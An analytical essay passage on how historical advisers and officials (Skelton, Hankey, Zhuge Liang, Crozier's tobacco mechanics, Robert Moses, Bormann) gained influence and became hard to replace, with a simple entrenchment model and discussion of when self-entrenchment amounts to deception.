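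In 1930 Skelton turned down the chance to return to Queen's as its principal. If Bennett had badly wanted him gone, he could have encouraged Skelton to accept, and nobody would have called it a dismissal. The offer also meant that Skelton depended on Bennett much less than Wolsey had depended on Henry VIII.

Skelton was hard to replace in 1930 partly because of how he had arranged the office. Christie had left, Pearson had been in the department for two years, and Norman Robertson, who would eventually succeed Skelton, had been there for one. Every paper went through Skelton, so only he knew everything. Hillmer blames this arrangement on temperament and overwork, and describes Skelton as aware of his failings as a manager. Skelton probably didn't plan to make himself necessary, though the arrangement had some of the same effect as deliberately training no deputy.

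Bennett kept Skelton on without adopting his views. At the 1932 Imperial Economic Conference in Ottawa, Skelton opposed closer economic integration of the Empire, but the members still made preferential trade agreements with one another.

#### When he disagreed with King

King and Skelton were friends who took holidays together, but they disagreed often enough to leave a record of who won. Hillmer's chapter covers the disputes of the 1920s, and Crowley covers the approach of war.

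| When | What Skelton wanted | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 1927 | No $500,000 mansion for Canada's new legation in Washington | King helped Vincent Massey, the head of the legation, to get it |
| Late 1920s | More missions abroad and a complete separation from Britain's interests | King opened no more missions for another decade and refused the separation |
| September 1938 | No promise of support for Britain before a war began | King wanted to make one; a senior minister stopped him, but he later hinted at intervention |
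| September 1938 | A limited effort if war came, with no mass army and no conscription | The government adopted the plan |
| September 1939 | No immediate entry into the war | Canada declared war a week after Britain |

Skelton's clearest success came after he had accepted that he would lose the argument over whether Canada should follow England into war. He had told his wife that King would take Canada in "with all banners flying" as soon as England went in. So at dinner on 27 September 1938 he gave King a plan for fighting a war that the country could tolerate. He argued that Quebec and Ontario farmers would accept the war as long as their sons did not have to go. King took notes. On the way home Skelton met a Liberal senator, who said the plan would let the party compete in Quebec, where it would otherwise lose every seat. In August 1939 King read the Cabinet a statement based on the plan.

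King therefore had a good electoral reason to take this advice. Skelton decided much of how Canada would enter the war, but not whether it would.

Ernest Lapointe, the justice minister and leader of the French-speaking Liberals, was the person who could stop King. He had threatened to resign in 1935 if the government backed military sanctions against Italy, and he raised the possibility again in January 1939. During the Czech crisis King telegraphed a draft commitment to him in Geneva, and Lapointe flatly rejected it. Skelton was giving King much the same advice, but he lacked Lapointe's power to split the Liberal Party.

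King still worried about Skelton's influence. After three weeks together on a Caribbean cruise in October 1938, he wrote in his diary that Skelton was the best of counsellors but "seeks to dominate one's thought", and that King had to control policy himself. The next year he decided that he had let the isolationists in the department control him too much, so he ignored their advice about the war, but he kept Skelton in his post. Skelton was bitter and complained in August 1939 that Canada was still being treated as a colony, but he worked for the war effort once the country was at war.

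Even with that record, he did not dominate Canadian foreign policy as a whole. An older version of the entry in The Canadian Encyclopedia calls him the leading civil servant of his time, who influenced domestic as well as foreign policy. He settled much ordinary business, but on the few questions that mattered most to King, he made proposals and King chose among them.

#### What changed when he died

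Skelton died of a heart attack in January 1941 while driving through Ottawa. Pearson wrote that the loss of one man had seldom meant so much to any organisation. Because his death was unexpected and came in the middle of a war, it is a fairly severe test of how much the government needed him.

Robertson took over that year. King had earlier borrowed him for his own staff, and the Privy Council Office's *Norman Alexander Robertson, Former Clerk of the Privy Council (1949-1952)* records that Skelton agreed reluctantly and wanted him back. Robertson directed Canadian diplomacy for the rest of the war with help from Pearson and Wrong, according to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Norman Alexander Robertson*. All three had joined the department under Skelton.

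The department also began a reorganisation that Skelton had never wanted. McKenzie (2009), in *A.D.P. Heeney*, describes him as neither good at administration nor interested in it, and Pearson had complained about this while Skelton was alive. In 1941 the department set up four divisions, although it drew them partly around the interests of its senior officers, and Robertson was notoriously disorganised himself. The department grew from about 200 employees, with representatives in seven countries, at the start of the war to 1,353 employees and 49 offices abroad by 1951. The war and its aftermath would have forced much of this growth on anyone, so it doesn't prove that Skelton had been holding the department back, but it does suggest that his colleagues could manage without him.

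Bennett and Pearson may both have been right about how much Skelton mattered at the time each described. His recruits were beginners in 1930 but had a decade or more of experience by 1941. Skelton had become steadily easier to replace because he hired very able people and kept them.

### Maurice Hankey

Maurice Hankey, a former Royal Marines officer, became the first secretary to the British Cabinet in December 1916 and kept the job until 1938. Until then the Cabinet, the committee of senior ministers that governs Britain, had met without a regular agenda or minutes. Prospect's *Cabinet secretaries* quotes Hankey's complaints about ministers scrambling to get their pet subjects discussed, and about "humiliating and dangerous doubts" over what they had decided. David Lloyd George, who became prime minister that December, replaced the Cabinet with a small War Cabinet and gave it a secretariat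 under Hankey.

Hankey's staff collected papers from departments, circulated them before meetings, wrote down the conclusions and told departments what they had to do. This gave him several ways to influence policy, since whoever prepares an agenda can affect which subjects ministers reach while they still have the energy to argue, and officials act on the wording of the conclusions. He also served five prime ministers as Cabinet Secretary, so each new one inherited an official who remembered what earlier governments had tried and why they had dropped it.

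Canada later copied the system. In 1938 King hired Arnold Heeney as his principal secretary and compared the job to Hankey's. McKenzie describes how Heeney brought in agendas and minutes after 1940 while King resisted them. Until then, King had decided what ministers would discuss, and they had relied on his memory of what they had agreed. Circulating papers in advance also gave ministers time to think about their positions before they heard his. Much of the power King lost therefore went to the other ministers rather than to Heeney.

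A secretary gains more by slanting the record, but ministers seem to have trusted Hankey not to. 1914-1918-Online's *Hankey, Maurice Pascal Alers Hankey, Baron* (2015) cites Lloyd George's testimony that nobody disputed the accuracy of Hankey's minutes. Lloyd George had appointed Hankey and depended on him, so he was hardly neutral. But the other ministers present could remember what they had said, and they had strong reasons to object if Hankey misreported it.

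#### Intrigue under Asquith

The more serious charge concerns the years before Hankey had the title, when he was secretary of the Committee of Imperial Defence, which planned for war. He worked closely with Lloyd George's predecessor, H. H. Asquith. *Secretary of Everything Important*, a thesis on Hankey's role in 1914 and 1915, rejects the usual picture of a neutral official who guided ministers without pushing them. According to the thesis, he used his informal influence with Asquith to manipulate decisions and advance his own strategy, contrary to how he later presented himself.

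Hankey certainly had a strategy. In late December 1914 he wrote a memorandum proposing, among other things, an attack on Turkey as a way around the deadlock in France. Sending the prime minister a war plan went well beyond a secretary's note-taking, but Asquith knew who had written it and could ask his generals and admirals about it. Such open advocacy is compatible with honest service. "Manipulate" implies something worse, such as Hankey presenting his own plan to Asquith as the general view.

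His influence had limits even then. In March 1915 he warned Asquith that nobody had properly planned a landing at the Dardanelles, the straits leading to Constantinople. The naval attack went ahead two days later and failed, as did the later landings. He also pressed for a joint secretariat to manage the alliance with France and the other powers, without success until the allies created a Supreme War Council in 1917.

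Hankey's private access to Asquith helped to make him the obvious choice in 1916, so it is hard to tell whether he would have risen without it. But it cannot explain why he kept his position for the next twenty years. Asquith lost power in December 1916, and the prime ministers who kept Hankey afterwards owed him nothing for that access.

#### The attack of 1922

By 1922 critics associated the Secretariat with Lloyd George's highly personal way of governing. *The Cabinet Secretariat*, published in The Spectator on 10 June, argued that no other recent innovation needed watching so closely, both for its cost and for its effect on the constitution. The House of Commons debated it the following week, and the government won by 205 to 111. Lloyd George told the House that no future government could manage without the Secretariat. The Spectator (1922) disagreed and urged the next government to abolish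 it at once.

Andrew Bonar Law, a Conservative, became prime minister in October. He had promised during the election to end the Secretariat in its existing form, and the Treasury wanted to absorb it. On 27 November a member of Parliament asked him what had become of it. He replied, according to Hansard's *Cabinet Secretariat*, that the staff was now much smaller, that the Treasury's budget would cover it, and that Hankey was still secretary. He described Hankey's job as providing whatever secretarial service the Cabinet needed to do its business.

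The attack therefore did a good deal of damage without removing Hankey. Bonar Law cut the office's staff and tightened control of its money, but he kept Hankey on to write the minutes, partly because Hankey was good at the work and partly because ministers used to a written record didn't want to go back to arguing about what they had agreed. *Secretary of Everything Important* and other evidence of private influence give no reason to think that he threatened anyone to save his job. Bonar Law objected mainly to the size and status of the office, so Hankey did not face a determined attempt to dismiss him personally.

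#### One man's posts, three successors

*Maurice Hankey* (2012), an article on the British government's history blog, credits Hankey more than anyone else with establishing the modern Cabinet system. When he retired in 1938, the government divided his three posts among three people. Edward Bridges became Cabinet Secretary, Hastings Ismay became secretary of the Committee of Imperial Defence, and Rupert Howorth became clerk of the Privy Council, the body that issues formal orders in the monarch's name.

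The government needed three people to replace Hankey, which is some evidence of how much responsibility he had accumulated. It also means that no single successor had to do everything he had done. A little over a year later Britain was at war, and the system he had built worked without him. The government may have lost some coordination when it split the posts. But although Hankey's memory had made him useful, he had also kept minutes for 22 years, so the government lost no essential knowledge when he left.

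### Zhuge Liang

Zhuge Liang had much more power than either of the modern officials. He served Liu Bei, a warlord who proclaimed himself emperor in south-western China in 221, after the Han dynasty collapsed, and claimed to be continuing it. Zhuge was chancellor of Liu Bei's state, which historians call Shu Han. It was weaker than its two rivals, Wei in the north and Wu in the east.

In 222 Wu destroyed Liu Bei's army. The next year, dying at a fortress on the Yangtze, Liu Bei sent for Zhuge. Chen Shou recorded his words in *Records of the Three Kingdoms*, the standard history of the period, written later in the third century. Liu Bei called Zhuge ten times as able as the emperor of Wei and asked him to help the heir if the heir was worth helping. If the heir lacked ability, he said, "you may take it yourself". Zhuge wept and promised to serve loyally until death. Liu Bei then told his son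 Liu Shan, who was about sixteen, to treat the chancellor as a father.

Zhuge governed until he died in 234. He had his own staff and was also governor of the province that made up most of the state, and Chen Shou writes that he decided every matter, great or small. He clearly dominated the government, but the dying emperor had largely handed him that power. Zhuge also led the army himself, first in the south in 225 and then in repeated campaigns against Wei from 228. He was a regent and a general as well as an adviser, so his power is poor evidence of what advice alone can achieve.

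#### What Liu Bei meant

Chen Shou admired the deathbed scene and took the offer as a sign of complete trust. Sun Sheng, a fourth-century historian, thought the offer reckless. He argued that if Zhuge was loyal, he did not need to hear it, and if he was not, the emperor had invited him to seize the throne. Sun thought the arrangement had worked by luck, because Liu Shan was weak and unsuspicious and Zhuge was strong enough to deter others from making trouble.

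More cynical readers have taken the offer as a test, or as a way of forcing Zhuge to swear loyalty in front of witnesses. Some modern readers think the Chinese verb could mean choosing another heir, presumably one of Liu Shan's brothers, rather than taking the throne. We cannot tell what Liu Bei intended from one reported sentence. He also appointed a second regent, the general Li Yan, which suggests that he did not want to rely entirely on Zhuge's honesty.

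#### His conduct as regent

Chen Shou had reasons both to praise Zhuge and to belittle him. He came from Shu and had served there, but he wrote for the Jin dynasty, whose founder was the grandson of Zhuge's chief military opponent. A later history reports that Zhuge had punished Chen's father. Chen's judgement is mixed, which makes it more believable. He praises Zhuge for rewarding even enemies who served the state well and punishing even friends who broke the law, and he ranks him with the great administrators of the past. But he also notes that Zhuge campaigned year after year without success, and suggests that generalship was not his strength.

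Other details support the favourable part. Zhuge told Liu Shan that he would leave no surplus wealth when he died, and Chen Shou reports that this was true. After a subordinate lost a crucial battle in 228, Zhuge executed him and asked to be demoted himself. Liu Shan lowered Zhuge's rank by three grades but let him carry on with the chancellor's work, so the demotion did not reduce his power.

There is also evidence that Zhuge used his position against possible rivals. In 231 he had Li Yan stripped of office and banished. Li had failed to deliver grain to the army and then tried to shift the blame, which Zhuge proved with Li's own letters. The charge seems to have been true, but the dismissal also removed the only other regent Liu Bei had appointed. In a memorial of 227, written before he left for the front, Zhuge told the emperor which officials to consult about palace and military business.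 He chose these officials himself, though by most accounts they were capable.

Some people at the time were suspicious of Zhuge. When he died, an official named Li Miao told the emperor, Liu Shan, that a minister with such a strong army had been a danger to the throne, and that his death was good news for the imperial family. Liu Shan had Li Miao executed, either because he revered Zhuge or because he couldn't risk letting anyone say this while Zhuge's appointees were running the government.

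Liu Shan never tried to remove Zhuge, so nobody can say whether he would have succeeded. A work written in Wei quotes him as saying that the Zhuge family governed while he performed the sacrifices, but its author was reporting on an enemy court. Zhuge's earlier years under Liu Bei, an experienced adult ruler, better show how much his advice could achieve without the regency. After the defeat of 222, Zhuge lamented that Fa Zheng, another of Liu Bei's advisers, was no longer alive, because Fa could have stopped the emperor from attacking Wu. He was admitting that Fa had been better able than he was to change Liu Bei's mind.

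The state lasted 29 years after Zhuge's death. Liu Shan never appointed another chancellor and divided the work among other officials, starting with Jiang Wan, whom Zhuge had privately recommended. Two of Zhuge's senior subordinates fought each other during the army's retreat, and one of them was killed. But the government held together, and the large northern campaigns stopped for years, which may have been good for a poor state.

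### Influence without defiance

All three men had wide influence, and deception or threats explain little of it. Skelton sometimes flattered King, and Hankey may have manipulated Asquith, but each became more useful to later governments by doing a lot of work well. Rules against lying, patronage and threats would not have prevented most of what they achieved. So the claim about honest advisers holds for wide influence, at least over business that the ruler is content to delegate.

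King chose Skelton because they already agreed on much of foreign policy, so some of the advice King followed probably changed nothing. Counting how often a ruler follows an adviser overstates the adviser's effect when the ruler picked someone who shared his opinions. Bennett is a better test because he inherited Skelton from a rival party and disagreed with him about the Empire. Bennett still kept him for five years, which suggests that even an unsympathetic prime minister valued his competence.

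The evidence that honest service protected them from removal is weaker. Bennett thought about dismissing Skelton and changed his mind, and Bonar Law cut Hankey's office but kept Hankey. Both prime ministers could have gone further but decided it wasn't worth it. Christie was also an expert with no reputation for plotting, and he lost his place simply because a new prime minister disliked working with him. Honest advisers who failed in this way rarely get biographies, so looking only at the survivors makes honesty seem safer than it was.

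Honest service did not enable any of them to defy a ruler. Skelton lost to King over the Washington mansion and the war, and Hankey could not persuade Asquith to delay the Dardanelles campaign. Zhuge may have been able to defy Liu Shan, but he would have relied on his army and his authority as regent. When these advisers prevailed, the ruler was usually undecided, or had settled on a goal and wanted someone to work out the details. Lapointe blocked King by threatening to resign, which could have broken the government, but Skelton had no comparable leverage.

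## Becoming hard to replace without lying

Oscar Skelton seems to have become hard to replace by accident. An adviser can also arrange it on purpose and still tell no lie.

Self-entrenchment increases the replacement loss, V − S + C, without improving the adviser's work. An adviser who trains no successor keeps down S, the value of the best substitute. One who leaves knowledge unwritten raises C, the disruption of changing advisers, because a newcomer has to rediscover it. Designing a system that no one else can run does both, and so does combining posts. A ruler who dismisses the holder of five offices has five vacancies at once, and few candidates could fill them all. Dividing the posts, as the British government did with Maurice Hankey's, avoids that problem.

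### The mechanics of the tobacco monopoly

The factory mechanics who inspired Hickson's theory of departmental power entrenched themselves on purpose, and Michel Crozier studied in detail how they did it. The French state tobacco monopoly, where the mechanics worked, ran thirty factories with about 10,000 workers in the 1950s. Crozier disguises it as the "Industrial Monopoly" in *O Fenômeno Burocrático*, the Portuguese edition of his 1963 book.

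His team did a month's pilot study elsewhere, then closely observed three factories in the Paris region. They interviewed a sample of the production workers, half the maintenance workers, and all the workshop supervisors and managers, then discussed the results with each group. They also did a lighter study of about two-thirds of the thirty factories, visiting each and holding long, open interviews with the managers.

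Formal rules covered almost everything in these factories. Head office set the production targets, and workers got their places at the machines by seniority. But nobody could write a rule for when a machine would stop or how long the repair would take. Machines stopped often because the raw material varied. If one stood idle for more than an hour and a half, the production workers, most of whom were women, had to work harder afterwards to make up the lost output. If the repair took longer still, they could be given unpopular odd jobs for less pay, or a reshuffle by seniority could break up their team. Each mechanic looked after three or six machines, and nobody else in the workshop could repair them.

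The mechanics deliberately kept their knowledge of the machines to themselves. They never explained a repair, and the one thing they would not forgive was a production worker adjusting her own machine. The researchers searched all three factories for written instructions on adjustment, maintenance and repair and found none, although head office had manuals. Crozier concluded that the mechanics had made the manuals disappear from the workshops. New mechanics had to learn the settings slowly from their older colleagues. Bad filing might explain some of the missing manuals, but not why the mechanics refused to answer questions.

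The mechanics had no formal authority over the production workers, but the workers talked about them the way people talk about a difficult boss. "We depend on them," one said, adding that the mechanics were the ones in charge. Of 92 workers in the departments where stoppages were a serious problem, 33% said the mechanics did what they could to repair a machine quickly, 55% said it depended on the mechanic, and 12% said the mechanics did not do what they should.

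In two of the factories, the researchers compared the machine operators, who dealt with the mechanics every day, with the workers who fed and emptied the machines and never had to deal with them. Only 5% of the operators said the mechanics didn't make an effort, compared with a quarter of the other workers. Yet the operators complained more about the maintenance service in general, so Crozier took their mildness towards the mechanics as a sign that they depended on them. The comparison covers only 58 people, and some of the workers' complaints were more about the past than the present.

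The mechanics' advantage came from leading the unions as well as from knowing the machines. A strike was likely to fail without them. The production workers put up with the mechanics partly because the alliance between the two groups protected the seniority rules, which kept supervisors from moving people around at will.

The managers were dependent too. The technical engineer, in charge of maintenance, ranked below the assistant director, in charge of production. But the assistant director could not check the engineer's work, because he did not understand it. One assistant director complained that he constantly had to telephone the engineer for help, which he found humiliating for a graduate of the École Polytechnique, the elite school that supplied the directors. An engineer told the researchers that he had firm control of his men, so the director had to go where the engineer wanted. Crozier's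 team found acute conflict between engineer and assistant director in 16 of 20 management teams. The engineers also tried to keep their job vaguely defined, even though this gave them more work, because a clear definition would have let others take over parts of it.

None of this made the mechanics or engineers dominant. Making themselves hard to replace let them delay or spoil changes they disliked, but it gave them very little say in other decisions, and Paris decided what the factories produced. The engineers were badly paid by the standards of private industry, and the monopoly reserved the directors' posts for graduates of the École Polytechnique, however much a factory relied on its engineer.

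The mechanics' position also depended on how the monopoly ran its factories, since other factories in France and abroad coped much better with similar stoppages. In *The Bureaucratic System of Organization*, a chapter from the English edition, Crozier traces their privileges to "the impossibility of introducing a rule" for their work. He adds that experts gain independence when an organisation regulates everyone else more tightly, because fewer uncertainties remain for people to bargain over.

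Crozier had seen the reverse in a provincial government office. Technical experts lost influence as their decisions became routine. A junior official with much simpler work gained more influence than they had, because he dealt with the public, whose unpredictable reactions could damage the office's reputation. Crozier thought experts generally undermine their own position, since other people can follow a method once somebody has written it down. A ruler who wants to stop depending on an expert can therefore pay somebody to write down what the expert does, though the expert has every reason not to help.

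### Investments that suit one manager

A manager with a budget can make himself hard to replace by building things that nobody else knows how to run. The American economists Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny modelled this in *Management Entrenchment* (1989). In their model, a manager chooses the company's investments, and the owners can replace him if a rival would leave them better off. He therefore puts too much money into projects that are worth more under his management than under anyone else's. The larger this difference in value, the more extra pay, comfort or freedom he can demand before the owners would do better to dismiss him.

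Suppose he has 100 to spend on one of two projects, and changing managers costs nothing in itself.

| Project | Value under the present manager | Value under the best rival |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 120 | 125 |
| Tailor-made | 110 | 80 |

If he chooses the ordinary project, the owners replace him and make a profit of 25. If he chooses the tailor-made one, a rival would turn it into a loss of 20, so they keep him and make 10. His choice costs them 15 but saves his job. He can also demand more pay. If he asks for an extra 15, the owners lose 5, but they still keep him because dismissing him would lose them 20. He could ask for almost 30 before they were better off without him.

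He does not have to lie about any of these figures. The scheme works because he commits the money before the owners can stop him. If the owners approved each investment in advance and knew what it would be worth to a successor, they would choose the ordinary project.

It is harder to judge a manager whose tailor-made project would be worth 140 under him and 80 under a rival. He should recommend it, because the owners would make 40 instead of 25. It also gives him a replacement loss of 60, twice as large as in the first example. In both companies, an outsider would see a manager running something that only he can run well. One way to tell them apart is to ask whether he would still recommend the project if he expected to leave. If the chance that he leaves before it pays off is p, the project is worth 140 − 60p on average, which is less than the alternative's 125 when p is above one in four.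 An honest manager who is thinking of leaving would have to tell the owners before they decide.

### Robert Moses

Robert Moses used several of these methods in New York. Between 1924 and 1968 he built parks, bridges, parkways and housing for successive mayors and governors without ever winning an election. At his peak he held twelve posts at once. Robert Caro's biography *The Power Broker* (1974) is the fullest account of how he did it. The book is hostile to Moses but draws on hundreds of interviews and many documents.

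#### Laws he wrote himself

Moses drafted many of the laws under which he worked. In 1924, as an aide to Governor Al Smith, he wrote a bill creating a park commission for Long Island, which he then ran. According to Caro, the bill allowed the commission to "appropriate" land and defined the word only by reference to an older conservation law. Under that law, officials could take possession first and settle the price later. The legislature passed the bill, and Long Island's landowners found out afterwards what it allowed.

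Ten years later, Mayor Fiorello La Guardia wanted Moses to run the city's parks. Moses drafted a law that merged the five boroughs' parks departments into one and allowed an unpaid state official to head it, so he could accept the job without giving up his state posts. That year he also joined the board of the Triborough Bridge Authority, a public body building a bridge between Manhattan, Queens and the Bronx. It sold bonds to fund the construction and would repay them from tolls.

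President Franklin Roosevelt, an old enemy of Moses, then tried to get him off the board. The bridge depended on federal money, and at the end of 1934 Roosevelt's interior secretary, Harold Ickes, barred federal money for any authority with a city official on its board. Moses gave the story to the newspapers, there was an outcry, and in March 1935 Ickes let him stay. The bond contracts that later protected the authority did not yet exist, and another official could have finished the bridge. Moses survived because the public liked the parks he had already built and Roosevelt did not think the fight worth continuing.

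The bond contracts came a few years later. Lawmakers had meant such authorities to be temporary. Once the tolls had paid off the bonds, the authority would close and the city would take over the bridge. Moses drafted amendments that let Triborough replace old bonds with new ones, so it never had to pay off its debt and close. He then had the authority's powers written into its contracts with the bondholders. The United States Constitution forbids states from passing laws that impair contracts, so neither the city nor the state could take those powers back without the bondholders' consent while the bonds were outstanding. In Caro's account, La Guardia and the legislators did not realise what they had approved.

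These contracts protected the authority better than they protected its chairman, since a mayor could still decline to reappoint Moses when his term ended. But they gave him toll income that no politician could redirect. He used some of it to keep engineers drawing up plans, so when construction money became available, he often had a project ready and other officials had not started designing theirs.

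#### The resignation threats

Moses threatened to resign so often that La Guardia had a pad of resignation forms printed, with blanks for the post and the date. Because Moses held several posts, he could respond to a quarrel over one by threatening to leave them all. In January 1954 the new mayor, Robert Wagner, reappointed him to two city posts but not to his seat on the planning commission. According to Caro, Moses threatened to give up the others, filled in an appointment form himself and put it in front of Wagner, who signed it.

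Bismarck had also used the threat of resignation on his emperor. The threat works only while the ruler believes losing the adviser would be worse than giving way. In late 1962 Governor Nelson Rockefeller asked Moses, who was nearly 74, to hand over the chairmanship of the state parks council to the governor's brother Laurance. Moses said he would resign from his other state posts too, including the Long Island park commission and the state power authority, and Rockefeller accepted his resignations.

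Other people took over the parks and the power stations, and the state managed without Moses. Rockefeller, who had just won re-election, suffered little political damage from the decision. By then, scandals over slum clearance and quarrels in the newspapers had hurt Moses's reputation, so he could no longer count on the kind of outcry that had saved him in 1935. Either the replacement loss had shrunk without Moses noticing, or earlier mayors and governors had overestimated it.

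Moses kept control of Triborough for another five years. In 1968 Rockefeller merged it into a new transport authority and left him without a real job there. The bondholders could have fought the merger under their contracts, but their trustee, the Chase Manhattan Bank, settled. Another of the governor's brothers headed the bank. The contracts had protected Moses well against the city and the state, but the bondholders cared about their money and had no obligation to him.

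#### What the people who could have stopped him knew

All the steps in the table were lawful, but Moses did not take all of them openly.

| Step | Did the people who could stop it understand it? |
|---|---|
| The 1924 power to take land | Probably not; the meaning lay in a reference to another law |
| The 1934 law letting him hold state and city posts together | Yes; La Guardia wanted him to have both |
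| The later accumulation of posts | Yes; mayors and governors made the appointments |
| The Triborough amendments and bond contracts | The text was public, but Caro thinks they missed its effect |
| The threats to resign | Yes; the threats worked only because the mayor or governor understood them |

The evidence about what legislators understood is weaker than the evidence about what the laws allowed. A politician who had voted for an unpopular power had a good reason to say later that he hadn't noticed it, and legislators are supposed to read bills. But a drafter who puts an important power into a cross-reference probably hopes that nobody will look it up. If Caro is right, the land clause and the bond contracts count as deception, because Moses withheld something the legislators would have wanted to know. Caro also describes him steering legal fees and insurance commissions to politicians,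 which is patronage. Moses is a mixed case, and his open accumulation of posts is the clearest example of self-entrenchment.

Caro blames Moses for "the Fall of New York" in his subtitle, and describes him destroying neighbourhoods for expressways and leaving public transport short of money. Hilary Ballon and Kenneth Jackson published a more favourable collection of essays, *Robert Moses and the Modern City*, in 2007. Jackson argued that New York could not have recovered from its later decline without the roads, bridges and parks that Moses built. He pointed out that other American cities also drove highways through neighbourhoods in those years, and that Moses did not use his posts to get rich. In her essay on slum clearance, Ballon presented Moses as working within a federal programme whose terms he had not set, although he used it faster and on a larger scale than other cities did.

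They disagree with Caro much more about what Moses built than about how he kept his posts. If Jackson is right, the work was worth more than Caro allowed, and mayors had better reasons to put up with the threats. But the comparison with other cities weakens the case that New York needed Moses in particular. Chicago and Detroit built their expressways without him, so somebody else could have built many of New York's, though perhaps more slowly. His advantages in speed and preparation explain his rise better than the bond contracts do, since he was already powerful when he wrote the contracts.

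### Is it wrongdoing?

A treasurer who has trained no deputy can defend himself fairly well. He can say that nobody told him to train one, that the king can see the office has only one man and can appoint a second at any time, and that teaching takes time away from the accounts. A servant has no general duty to make himself easy to dismiss, any more than a tenant has a duty to help the landlord find a better tenant. He may also have few other protections. Crozier's mechanics could not rise to the posts they wanted and expected a reorganisation to take away what they had, so they understandably held on to their one advantage.

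However, the king employs a treasurer to look after the king's money, and what the treasurer knows is mostly about the king's affairs, learned on the king's time. The king's right to dismiss him is worth little if doing so would leave the king unable to find out his own debts. The king may also fail to see the danger, because although he knows there is no deputy, only the treasurer knows how much he has left unwritten.

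The best argument that a treasurer has a duty to prepare for his own replacement is that he may fall ill or die, even if the king never wants him gone. Skelton's department coped with his sudden death because he had hired people who could do the work. A treasurer who cares about the king's finances has to care what happens to them after his death, and preparing for his death is almost the same as preparing for his dismissal. If he avoids these preparations because he fears dismissal, he is putting his own position ahead of the job.

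A treasurer without a deputy may still be honest, since he may be overworked or have nobody suitable to train. But this argument suggests that an honest servant owes the ruler at least a plain warning, such as "if I died tonight, nobody could pay the army next month", and full co-operation if the ruler then orders a remedy. Giving the warning takes almost no effort, and it distinguishes the overworked treasurer from the scheming one, who would rather the subject never came up. If he knows that the king would want the warning and decides not to give it, he is deceiving the king. The mechanics also became deceptive when they refused to explain repairs to the managers who employed them.

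It is less clear that he must train a successor without being ordered to, and that probably depends on the post. A gardener can leave that to his employer, but a chief minister usually controls the staff and the budget, so if he does not arrange for a successor, nobody else is likely to.

A ban on lying, bribery and threats would not cover the treasurer who becomes hard to replace without thinking about it, or the manager who picks a project tailored to their own skills and reports it accurately. To cover them, a ruler would need to require safeguards such as written records, a deputy who can run the office for a month, and advance approval for any system that only one person understands. Skelton would have failed some of these requirements in 1930, but by 1941 he would have met the one for a deputy.

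## Control of access and of appointments

A chief minister who keeps written records and trains a deputy may still decide who sees the king and who gets the next vacant post. Both powers tend to come with the job, because no ruler can read every letter or interview every tax collector, and he needs someone he trusts to sort the letters and suggest names. Maurice Hankey circulated the British Cabinet's papers and Oscar Skelton marked the examinations for Canada's foreign service, and neither caused much scandal by doing so. But the same tasks have made some secretaries more powerful than the ministers whose letters they sorted.

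### The antechamber

The German jurist Carl Schmitt made the best-known argument about access in *Dialogue on power and the access to rulers*, which he wrote in 1954 and the Russian Sociological Review printed in 2007. He argued that even an absolute ruler is one human being who cannot find out everything for himself, so he has to rely on reports and suggestions. People of any rank who supply them, including ministers, doctors, confessors and mistresses, get a share of his power. Schmitt pictured an antechamber in front of every room where somebody holds power, with a corridor leading to the ruler's ear.

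He thought no constitution could get rid of the antechamber, and that concentrating power made it more important. When one person decides everything, everyone else's plans depend on reaching that person, so people fight harder for access. The ruler grows isolated because he hears mainly from those around him.

Schmitt joined the Nazi Party in 1933 and wrote legal defences of Hitler's rule, but lost most of his influence after an SS newspaper attacked him in 1936. American prosecutors questioned him at Nuremberg in 1947. A theory in which only people with access to the ruler matter would have suited him after he lost his own influence.

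His argument holds only under certain conditions. A doorkeeper gains nothing if he lets everybody in. Keeping people out changes a decision only if the ruler cannot get their information another way and would have decided differently with it.

The number of other routes matters a great deal. Suppose a secretary wants to hide a failed harvest from the king, and the king has n other informants, each of whom will mention it with probability q. If they act independently, the news stays hidden with probability

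(1 − q)ⁿ

A secretary who wants to hide something from the king succeeds half the time if the king has one informant with an even chance of mentioning it. If the king has three such informants with independent sources, the secretary succeeds one time in eight. But if all three get their news from the secretary's own summaries, they will probably all miss it, and the king is hardly better off than if he had no informants.

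### Martin Bormann

Martin Bormann, a former estate manager, joined the Nazi Party in 1927. He was a poor speaker but a good organiser. In 1930 he set up a fund for members hurt in street fights, whose claims insurance companies did not want to pay. By 1932 it was collecting three million marks a year. Bormann alone decided who received money from it, and many members felt they owed him something.

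From 1933 Martin Bormann ran the office of Rudolf Hess, Hitler's deputy in the party. Hess had the title, but Bormann went everywhere with Hitler. He managed Hitler's money, rebuilt his mountain house, took notes of his conversation and summarised the day's events and requests for him. In May 1941 Hess flew to Britain on his own initiative to seek peace talks. Hitler abolished Hess's post and gave its duties to Bormann, as head of the Party Chancellery. In April 1943 he also made Bormann his official secretary.

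Much of this was useful clerical work. Hitler spent most of the war at his military headquarters and paid little attention to domestic business, so somebody had to reduce it to what he would listen to. He also seldom gave written orders. A request could reach him as a few sentences from Bormann, and the answer would go back the same way. Officials could not easily check whether Hitler had said it, or in what words.

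Hans Lammers headed the Reich Chancellery, the state office that linked Hitler with his ministers. According to Harvard Law School Library's *Transcript for IMT*, a lawyer at Nuremberg asked him in April 1946 about a well-known remark that the cabinet could turn into a "defeatist club". Lammers replied that he had heard the phrase from Bormann and that Hitler had never used it in front of him.

#### Who got in and who did not

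Lammers said that in the later years he saw Hitler at most ten times a year. Alfred Rosenberg, the minister for the occupied eastern territories, had great difficulty getting in at all and last saw Hitler towards the end of 1943.

Bormann profited from this isolation but did not create it. The cabinet last met in November 1937, when Bormann was still Hess's chief of staff. Lammers tried to revive it and drafted a decree that would have let ministers confer once or twice a month under Hermann Göring, but Hitler refused. Lammers then suggested the ministers might meet to drink beer, and Hitler told him this was none of his business. Hitler preferred his subordinates to compete, and without meetings the ministers could not compare what they had heard.

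Lammers's testimony about his distance from Hitler is doubtful because he expected to stand trial himself, and an American court convicted him in 1949. He also said he had learned of the extermination of the Jews only a few weeks before testifying. His account of the cabinet is easier to believe because it did little to excuse him.

Bormann could not cut off several people's access to Hitler. The generals saw Hitler at the daily military conferences. Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, had his own access, and Lammers suspected him of warning Hitler before Lammers came to ask about the deportation of the Jews. Bormann could not even exclude his younger brother Albert, with whom he was not on speaking terms. Albert was one of Hitler's personal adjutants and stayed until April 1945.

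In January 1943 Hitler put Bormann, Lammers and Field Marshal Wilhelm Keitel on a committee to centralise control of the war economy. The committee could have given these three men, who handled his party, state and military business, power over everyone else. But Göring, the propaganda minister Joseph Goebbels and the armaments minister Albert Speer worked together against it. It met eleven times and achieved almost nothing.

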